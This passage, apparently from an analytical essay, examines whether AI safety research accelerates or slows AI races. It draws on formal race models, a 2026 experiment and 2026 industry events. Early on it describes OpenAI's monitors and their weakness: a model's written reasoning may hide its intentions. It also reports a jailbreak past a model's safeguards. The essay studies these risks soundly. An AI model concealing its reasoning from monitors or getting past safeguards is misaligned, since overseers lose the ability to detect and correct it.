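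The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. None of this makes a model more capable, but under its own terms OpenAI could not resume the affected work until the protections were in place.

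Safety work caused this delay and later ended it. A developer that never tested for hacking ability and ignored security incidents would probably have kept training throughout, so OpenAI's safety work slowed it down compared with doing none. But if researchers had published suitable isolation and monitoring methods a year earlier, OpenAI might not have needed to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar point about itself, saying that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

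Avoiding a two-week pause is a speedup that benchmarks don't measure. Under the break-even rule based on Gan's main scenario, protections that saved two weeks would have to cut the danger by about 4% to make up for the speedup, if the most dangerous models also arrived two weeks earlier as a result. Good containment could plausibly cut it that much.

Monitoring also uses computing power, so making it more efficient would speed up research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If a new method could do the same job with 5%, OpenAI could run about 14% more monitored work on the same machines.

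The protections could also give false confidence. The investigators read a model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. If that doesn't work, the company will have resumed training under a monitor that misses the most important cases, those in which a model hides its intentions.

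### What earlier release adds to safety

Defenders of this kind of safety work can reply that releasing a model reveals faults that private testing misses. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to the model because Amazon researchers had found a narrower way past its safeguards. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks and trained a better classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests.

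This fault did little damage. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and it could withdraw the model while it worked on a fix. A mistake that nobody can undo could be much worse. Amazon was one of the partners with early access to Mythos Preview, so a longer restricted trial might also have exposed the weakness. The case supports careful testing by outsiders more than quick release to everyone.

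Safer release is also a benefit in itself. If a model will come out eventually, people are better off if it has classifiers, and patients gain nothing from a diagnostic model that stays in the laboratory. But some benefits don't require a general release. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws while the public had no access to it.

Another reply is that if independent researchers stopped, companies would develop their own, probably narrower, fixes because they would still want products that work. The maker of the cleaning robot might teach it to avoid babies without solving the general problem of how a robot should treat anything it could hurt. Society would then get less safe systems that are about as capable, at about the same time. This reply is strongest for the kinds of research companies would fund anyway, which are also the kinds Critch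 rated lowest. If he is right about companies' incentives, outside researchers can't speed up release much, because the companies would soon have done the work themselves.

### Safety findings that justify delay

Some safety research gives developers and governments a reason to wait. Critch thinks computer scientists can contribute most to existential safety by showing, before a legal demand is made, that it is technically feasible to meet. Companies can dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but they will find that harder if the methods already exist. OpenAI's monitoring could help in this way, because a company that investigates alarms within 30 minutes or stops the run would find it hard to tell a regulator that this can't be done.

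Commenters on Critch's later argument proposed another exception, for work that makes dangers visible, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and a demonstration in which researchers stripped the safeguards from one of Meta's open models. Another reader pointed out that this exception depends on publication, because a company that kept such a finding to itself could use it for its own ends.

Findings of this kind delayed both companies in 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview after seeing what the model could do to other people's software, and early evidence about Astra contributed to OpenAI's pause. But the same tests can clear a model for use. A test can slow down only developers that would have gone ahead without it, and speed up only those waiting for a good result. Anthropic delayed wide use of Mythos Preview by its staff for 24 hours to check the model's alignment, which it had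 not done for any earlier model, and the model passed.

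## When developers race, do cheaper safety methods lower the risk?

The firm that released its model at a 4% risk but not at 8% had no rivals. When developers race, a safety method can also change how fast they all develop AI. The competition step assumes that a method won't do this if it adds little capability. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of such races, in which each developer does what is best for itself given what the others do. They mostly chose their numbers for illustration, so their models can show how the competition step might fail, but not how often it fails.

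### Winning by taking fewer precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures enmity, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

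Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that they all choose the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the probability of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

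or the teams choose complete safety if this exceeds 1. With *µ* = 1, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) each choose a safety of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. With five bitter rivals it is 80%. If the two rivals halve their enmity, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues don't model a method that lowers the safety tax, but its effect follows from their equations. Suppose a new method halves the tax, so that a unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a point. This has the same effect as doubling *µ*, because the race depends only on the size of capabilities relative to the safety tax. The two bitter rivals would then choose complete safety, and the probability of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. No real method could do so much, but the result is encouraging because a lower safety tax leaves a team with less to gain by skimping on safety.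 Armstrong and colleagues recommend directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, and lowering the safety tax helps to create such an approach.

### Turning a safety breakthrough into speed

A later model gives a less hopeful answer. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts with a puzzling scenario. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. Yet several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

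Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app with the political scientist Robert Trager, explains the puzzle as risk compensation. Seat belts and bicycle helmets may encourage people to take more risks, though usually not enough to cancel the protection. AI developers may give up more of the protection because they also want to beat their rivals. In the model, which Trager developed with four colleagues in 2022, a developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, so developers choose a higher level.

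A simpler illustration shows how this could cancel a safety gain completely. Two developers choose speeds *x* and *y*. The first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), and if it wins, a disaster follows with probability *cx*. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a developer and every other outcome is worth 0, so the first developer chooses *x* to maximise

*x*/(*x* + *y*) × (1 − *cx*).

Going slightly faster raises a developer's chance of winning but lowers the chance that a win ends well. When both developers go at the same speed, *x*, the proportional gain per unit of speed is 1/(2*x*) and the proportional loss is *c*/(1 − *cx*). These are equal when the risk of disaster, *cx*, is one third, so each developer accepts that risk whatever the value of *c*. If *c* is 0.1, they go at a speed of 3.3. If a safety method halves *c* to 0.05 without adding any capability of its own, they double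 their speed to 6.7 and the risk is still one third.

This result depends on assuming that both developers get the method, that it halves the danger at every speed, and that only the danger stops them from going faster. It also depends on assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster and that each developer thinks a disaster is no worse than losing.

Changing the last assumption makes the race safer but doesn't make the method more useful. If each developer loses *d* in a disaster, whoever causes it, they accept a risk of 1/(3 + 2*d*). With *d* = 1, a disaster is as bad for them as winning is good, and they accept a risk of 20%. Halving *c* still doubles their speed and doesn't change the risk.

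The two models give different results because they treat the advantage from taking risks differently. In the illustration, a developer that doubles its risk doubles its speed, both before and after the breakthrough. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the cheaper method halves the number of points a team gains from the same cut in safety. A safety method is therefore more likely to lower the risk in a race if it reduces the lead a developer can gain by being reckless. A monitor that costs almost nothing to run might do this, because a rival that switched it off would save very little. A method that makes very large training runs safer might not, because larger runs would still produce stronger models.

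### When developers can't go any faster

Developers may also reach a top speed, for example because there are no more chips to buy. Suppose it is 4 in the illustration. Developers who think a disaster is no worse than losing (*d* = 0) go at 3.3 before the breakthrough, so the limit doesn't affect them. Afterwards they would like to go at 6.7 but can only go at 4, so the risk falls to 0.05 × 4 = 20%. The table compares them with the more careful developers (*d* = 1).

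| Danger per unit of speed, *c* | Careless developers' speed | Risk | Careful developers' speed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 33% | 2 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.025 | 4 | 10% | 4 | 10% |

The first halving of *c* makes the careless developers much safer but not the careful ones, who use the whole improvement to speed up. The second halving makes both safer. Modeling Cooperation draws the same conclusion from Trager's model. It expects safety improvements to help most when companies already operate at the performance boundary, the point at which extra performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are more likely to be there. Companies that have been holding back have room to speed up, so a small improvement may not lower the risk, and only a large one is sure to. The careful developers in the table still start with a lower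 risk, so these results are not a reason to care less about safety.

A safety method could also move the boundary. If the method that halves *c* to 0.05 also raises the top speed from 4 to 5, the risk falls only to 25%. If it raises the top speed to 6.7 or more, the careless developers lose the whole benefit. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that its model ignores this possibility, though it expects less risk compensation in this case than when companies are far from the boundary. A capabilities externality therefore does extra harm when developers are already going as fast as they can, because it lets them go faster, which offsets the safety gain.

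Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is highly unlikely to raise the total risk. In the model, the risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and one particular formula decides who wins. The group considers both conditions too restrictive to apply in practice. It expects developers' response to cancel some or all of the safety gain.

How much of a safety gain developers cancel by speeding up also depends on which danger the method removes. Suppose that, besides the danger from speed, there is a fixed 10% chance that someone steals the winner's model and uses it to cause a disaster. With *c* = 0.1 and no limit on speed, the careless developers go at a speed of 3 and the total risk is 40%. If better security removes the danger of theft, they speed up only to 3.3 and the risk falls to 33%. That is about two thirds of the reduction they would get if they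 didn't speed up, whereas halving *c* doesn't reduce the risk at all.

### Safety work that saves computing power

Some safety research also helps developers do more with the computers they have, as the makers of *Jiminy Cricket* did when they modified a software library. This is like a fall in the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how racing developers respond to such price changes. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety. If *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts it spends on each, then

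performance *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β* and safety *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*).

Here *s* is the developer's odds of avoiding a disaster, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high *θ* means a large safety tax. Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and less likely if *θ* is smaller.

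For example, suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a developer with a 75% chance of avoiding disaster buys four times as much computing power, divided as before. If *θ* is 2, its odds fall from 3 to 1.5 and its chance of avoiding disaster drops to 60%. If *θ* is 0.5, its odds rise to about 4.2 and its chance improves to 81%. So cheaper computing power can raise the risk if safety gets much more expensive as models improve, but can lower it otherwise. A method that reduced *θ* could therefore make cheaper computing power lower the risk where it would have raised it.

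Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidies for a single developer. A large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as one wants, because the other developers can hardly compete and the subsidised one can afford plenty of safety, but a small subsidy can increase the danger. Helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually makes the race safer, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful often makes it more dangerous. They solved the model by computer for particular values, so these are tendencies that may not hold in every case.

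### Rival states and small improvements

Governments might also use a safety improvement to justify deploying something they would otherwise hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing to use a new technology such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

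In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster when a state deploys it, both states can hold off deploying it while one is still ahead. If the chance is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they can. A safety improvement that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements lower the risk, because both states are already deploying the technology.

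The states face the same problem as the lone firm, except that one state's decision to deploy puts pressure on the other. Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation and distinguish it from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm.

They found that safety improvements lower risk more reliably when enmity between developers is high, because these rivals would deploy dangerous AI even without the improvements. Lowering enmity still never raises the overall risk in their model.

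These results conflict with Modeling Cooperation's view that a net rise in risk is highly unlikely. One reason is that the states in Stafford and colleagues' model choose between a few distinct versions, and the improvement applies only to the most powerful one, so a small change can push both states from the safe choice to the dangerous one. The draft also focuses on the safest equilibrium, the safest combination of choices that neither state would want to leave. If the states were already behaving recklessly, the same improvement would help.

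Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can make a powerful weapon substantially safer. For example, major armed forces have avoided fully autonomous weapons for fear of killing civilians by mistake, and a modest safety improvement might persuade them to use these weapons too early. Researchers could also make a weaker version of a weapon safe, so that states use it instead of the powerful one.

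### Three AI companies in Gan's model

Gan makes a more detailed estimate by putting three companies into the model whose hazard equation underlies the break-even rule. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but if any company causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything.

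In this race, a company keeps the whole benefit of a head start but counts only a third of the hazard that its extra speed adds, because the other two companies bear the rest. It will accept another month of delay only if that lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If a common rule set the pace for all three companies to maximise their joint profits, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, which is an assumption because Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The model then gives 69 months for companies under the common rule.

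| Situation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Companies race, with 5% of computing power for safety | 75% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive and companies race | 66% |
| One company adopts the common pace and the others race | 57% |
| Every company gives safety 25% of its computing power and they race | 53.6% |
| Every company follows the common pace, with 5% for safety | 5.8% |
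| Every company follows the common pace, with 25% for safety | 4.1% |

More productive safety research would have cut the risk to 63% if the companies had kept their speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, this speed-up cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. That is much less than in the two-developer illustration, probably because in Gan's model quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles a company's speed, and the prize depends on how many months ahead the company arrives rather than on the ratio of speeds. Most of the gain remains, but a result that only just passed the break-even rule would fail it once rivals sped up in this way.

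When every company has to use 25% of its computing power for safety, each one raises its share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. Each would raise it further if it had any computing power left. This response is larger in the model than it would be in reality because the model's companies earn nothing from serving customers in the meantime. Real companies need that revenue, so they would have a reason to stop raising their research share earlier.

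The common pace is also far more extreme than most proposals for slowing down. It almost stops capability research, leaving it only 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%, which is still lower than with the larger safety share alone.

In Gan's analysis, companies race because the prize depends on speed and because they don't count all the hazard from their own research. A safety method removes neither cause. The share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. Making the prize independent of speed closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common pace if it is done first, but only 39% if companies already have to count all the hazard from their research. The average is about 65%, and it falls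 to 44% if the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

The model also implies that if the companies published all their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the common pace without any rule. No company could get ahead. Each company's research would move all three forward, so each would have to take into account the whole hazard its research added.

This result applies only if companies share everything immediately, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to avoid publishing capability gains. If companies keep the rest of their research secret, a single safety paper with a useful capability result doesn't remove the prize for arriving first. Even a short delay in sharing gives the publisher a head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings.

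### Could competitors slow down without a rule?

Gan's companies each choose one research share and keep it, so they can't respond as a race develops. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each of two firms can pause, race or change its speed at any time, and there is no danger until the leader's capability passes the rising safety threshold. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability rises and fall at a rate *β* as its rival's does. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a firm's top speed, and suppose that the hazard above the threshold has a constant value *λ*. The outcome then depends on how *λ* compares with two cutoffs:

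- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they can't sustain a safe pace together.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last but racing in every situation can't.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are stable at a hazard of 0.9. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer stable. But if a safety method instead halves the hazard to 0.45 and *g* stays at 0.5, only racing is stable.

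Safety research can therefore either discourage or encourage racing. Research that lets firms run stronger systems without danger raises the threshold, so they can stay below it more easily. But research that makes a disaster less likely after they pass the threshold makes racing more attractive. Halving the hazard still helps if the firms would have raced anyway, because it doubles the average time before a disaster, but it does harm if it leads them to abandon a safe arrangement they would otherwise have kept.

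Faster safety progress doesn't always end the race either. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises slowly enough as capability moves above it, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

Firms might pace themselves without a government rule, which is a more hopeful prospect than Gan's result, but this depends on them noticing when a rival speeds up. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same authors, firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop too, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

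### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee also provide oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

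The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before by going faster. It could lower the risk by getting companies to do more or better safety research. But even if it raised every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, which it doesn't require, the probability of catastrophe in the model would fall only to 53.6%. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each company choose its pace. A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold in the model either, since each company would gain by breaking it.

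Gan's model doesn't include the audits, so it may understate what they could do. An auditor might find a problem serious enough to make a company stop, as OpenAI did in August after a security incident and early test results. Audits could also help competitors trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could reveal a company's progress before it deploys a model, which would leave the company less time to race ahead unnoticed. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

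The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use these meetings to negotiate a common pace. However, competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, and Gan notes that even meeting to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks regulators should distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

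## Which developers adopt published safety methods, and does that ease competition?

A safety method only helps if developers use it. In question 8 of their sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether an approach strongly trades off against intelligence, other general capabilities or economic value. They treat a tick as evidence that companies won't use the approach unless firm regulations require it. Adversarial training gets a tick, and most companies don't use it for their image classifiers.

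Companies adopted RLHF because it made their models more helpful, but question 12 counts helpfulness as a sign of a capabilities externality. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a method that developers ignore and one that helps developers build AI faster.

Some methods could avoid both problems, such as a monitor that costs almost nothing to run and leaves the model unchanged. But a company still has to install the monitor and deal with false alarms, so it needs a reason to adopt it, such as a regulator, a customer who might sue or staff who might resign. Even without making the model more capable, a monitor that reassures these people may let the company release the model sooner, as Anthropic's classifiers did.

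A safety method is cheaper to adopt if it is published early in a system's development. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate that engineers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in development. Safety features cost more to add near the end, and some are impossible to add. A company might therefore accept a method while designing its next model but reject it a year later.

### How much will a developer give up for safety?

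Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* offers three explanations of why a developer gives up any usefulness for safety. In the most favourable, the developer is in a hurry but otherwise reasonable. It weighs the harm its own AI could do against the harm it could prevent by having a useful AI in time, such as a catastrophe caused by someone else's system. Researchers can help this developer by finding safety measures that sacrifice less usefulness. Pushing it to sacrifice more usefulness could do harm, because it already makes the trade that a concerned outsider would make.

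Other developers care less about safety but make some concessions to people who care more, such as valuable employees. Suppose a company will give up at most 5% of its model's usefulness. A monitor reduces usefulness by 4% and every other protection reduces it by at least 2%, so the company installs only the monitor. If researchers invent an equally good monitor that reduces usefulness by only 1%, the company can add one or two more protections within its limit. The new monitor then leads to more safety instead of more speed, provided that the company's managers don't keep the extra usefulness instead of adding protections.

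Developers that answer to regulators, governments or the public adopt whatever safety methods satisfy those outsiders. The outsiders may prefer a safeguard they can check to a better and less burdensome one they can't, so making a method less burdensome may do little to spread it. Redwood Research thinks such cases are plausibly more important than the simple compromise with employees.

The essay also mentions that capability research can increase a reasonable developer's safety budget if extra usefulness brings diminishing returns. A developer whose model already does most of what it needs loses little by giving up 5% of the model's usefulness. Safety research that also advances capabilities would then lead developers to adopt some of the extra safeguards it makes necessary. In a close race the returns may not diminish, because the last few per cent of usefulness can decide who wins.

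### Could safety research put reckless developers in front?

A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that optional safety methods can backfire. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

- More capable developers advance faster than less capable ones.
- Cautious developers advance more slowly than reckless ones.
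- Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers will adopt more of the new safety methods than reckless ones will.

If all four are true, each new safeguard slows only the developers that were already careful. The reckless ones pull ahead, attract investment and use their stronger models to speed up their research. If there were less safety research, careful developers would run only slightly more checks than their rivals, and a lucky breakthrough could still put a careful developer ahead.

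The post describes the premise that caution slows developers down as perhaps the weakest. OpenAI's figures give the premise some support, because a rival without similar monitoring could do about 20% more work on the same machines. If quadrupling computing power only doubles a developer's speed, as in Gan's model, the rival would advance about 10% faster and gain roughly two months over two years. Developers can also lose customers by being cautious. The post's example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, in which the government labelled the company a supply chain risk.

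But some safety work saves time or makes money. RLHF helped turn language models into products, and good containment might have prevented OpenAI's two-week pause. Anthropic withheld a model for safety reasons in 2026 and, according to METR, was also improving its models about twice as fast as before. It might have improved them even faster without its safeguards, but its success shows that a developer can be fairly cautious and remain among the leaders. The post's author accepts that the leading developers have had similar capabilities so far.

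METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to using AI in research, which also supports the premise that capable developers advance faster. But followers have an advantage too, because they can copy what the leader has shown to work.

Safety research could lower the total risk even if all four premises are true. Suppose a careful and a reckless developer are equally likely to build the most powerful AI, and the probability that it causes a catastrophe is 30% if the careful one builds it and 50% if the reckless one does. The average risk is 40%. Now suppose only the careful developer adopts a new method, which cuts its risk from 30% to 10%. The average risk then rises only if the careful developer's chance of building the most powerful AI falls from 50% to below 25%. If the method cuts its risk only to 25%, the average rises if that chance falls below 40%. The argument is therefore strongest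 against methods that slow a developer down a lot and add little safety.

The post concludes that governments must enforce safety standards and that funders should spend more on advocacy, ideally without cutting research budgets. An enforced standard would remove the careful developer's disadvantage, which the voluntary White House Accord can't do, though it wouldn't by itself end the race. As Critch argued, legal demands are harder to dismiss when suitable methods already exist, so enforcement is a reason to do some kinds of safety research sooner.

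### When customers pay for accidents

Adoption is less uneven when unsafe products lose money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. For example, travel agencies might use its chatbot to answer customers, and an agency would suffer if the chatbot gave bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider and the agencies can each pay for safety training. A firm's cost per sale is

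*a* + *b*/*N*^*β*,

where *N* is the effective amount of safety training, *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce and *β* measures how quickly training reduces it.

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. With five firms selling fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), *β* = 1 and little training by the provider, the formulas give about 1.9 times the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit. More competition doesn't always bring more safety, though, because adding firms also lowers each firm's profit, and with it the amount each invests.

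The provider's safety training helps every firm, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through access fees, so it may invest too little. A legal minimum raises investment, although a very strict one could make firms stop using the AI or drive the provider out of the market.

The model covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. It also has only one provider, so it can't show how rival developers would respond to each other. Its results give companies a reason to adopt methods that make chatbots less rude or less often mistaken, even without a law requiring it. But no customer pays extra to reduce a risk that falls on everyone, so the post's worry about uneven adoption remains strongest for the methods that matter most for existential risk.

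### Copying safeguards and loosening promises

Anthropic has long hoped that visible safety work would start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices to avoid looking careless. The best example is its own policy, published in September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, when 16 companies also promised such policies at a summit in Seoul. Governments were also pressing for these policies, so imitation explains only part of their spread.

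Project Glasswing is a less certain case. Ding notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) that OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity shortly after Anthropic's project gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. But OpenAI had started that programme in February, and the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing".

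Developers' promises to stop have not lasted as well. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that one company's commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Still, a developer will sometimes accept a short delay alone, as OpenAI did when it paused in August 2026.

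These cases fit question 8. Companies copied tests and written policies, which were a small burden, and loosened commitments that could have made them fall behind in the race. A published method is therefore more likely to spread if a company can use it without waiting for its rivals to adopt it too.

### An experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a rival's risk-taking. Their main analysis covers 338 online participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

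The company that had moved furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied shared it. A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If both players always chose Safe in a nine-round race, each earned 59 units. The table compares this with always choosing Unsafe. Its last two columns were calculated from the rules.

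| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Setback risk for a winner at that share | Average earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect to lose most of their earnings. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize and expect about 99 units. This temptation makes it hard for both players to keep choosing Safe.

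The experiment didn't support either of the predictions the researchers had registered before collecting data. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% didn't make participants more careful, and participants who preferred risky gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often, a small to moderate difference (about a third of a standard deviation). However, 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other groups, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

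The rival's last move was a better predictor. In a model without interactions between the predictors, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after it chose Safe. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. This fits both the spread of safety policies and their later loosening, but the analysis was exploratory and doesn't prove that one move caused the next.

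The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the effect that gives the paper its title, is weaker than the evidence that they copy a rival's recklessness. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and only when the analysis included first-round choices. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

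The experiment also found little risk compensation. When the maximum risk was 10% instead of 90%, participants chose Unsafe slightly more often. A winner's risk of a setback still fell from 51% to 6.4%, close to the 5.6% it would have been if participants' choices had stayed the same. One reason may be that they had no option faster than Unsafe, like developers already working at top speed. Participants were also playing for a few pounds, and a setback harmed only the winner.

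Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk. Their results are consistent with this advice, but they didn't test it, because every group faced the same competition.

### What safety work reveals to a rival

People in the experiment could always see their rival's progress. Real developers often can't, and safety publications are one way they find out. For instance, testing a model for a dangerous capability shows what that model can do. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race more dangerous.

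They start from Armstrong and colleagues' race but add luck. A competitor whose capability minus safety exceeds its rival's by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20. Competitors have little reason to skimp on safety when *m* is 1, because a small lead hardly helps.

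Competitors who learn that their capabilities are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close may drop precautions to get ahead. If the better performer always wins and enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 50%, but one that is 0.09 ahead chooses only 10%. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that.

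Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so it built up its own quickly. By 1961 the US had 40 and learnt that the Soviets had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviets launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the US learnt that they were further along than it had thought and gave its own satellite project new priority. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, because many other things affected both programmes.

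In their summary *Information in Risky Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI developers regularly publish capability results and still invest in safety. They attribute this to the uncertainty of progress. If progress becomes more predictable, so that extra computing power reliably produces a better model, a small known lead will matter more and publication could become riskier.

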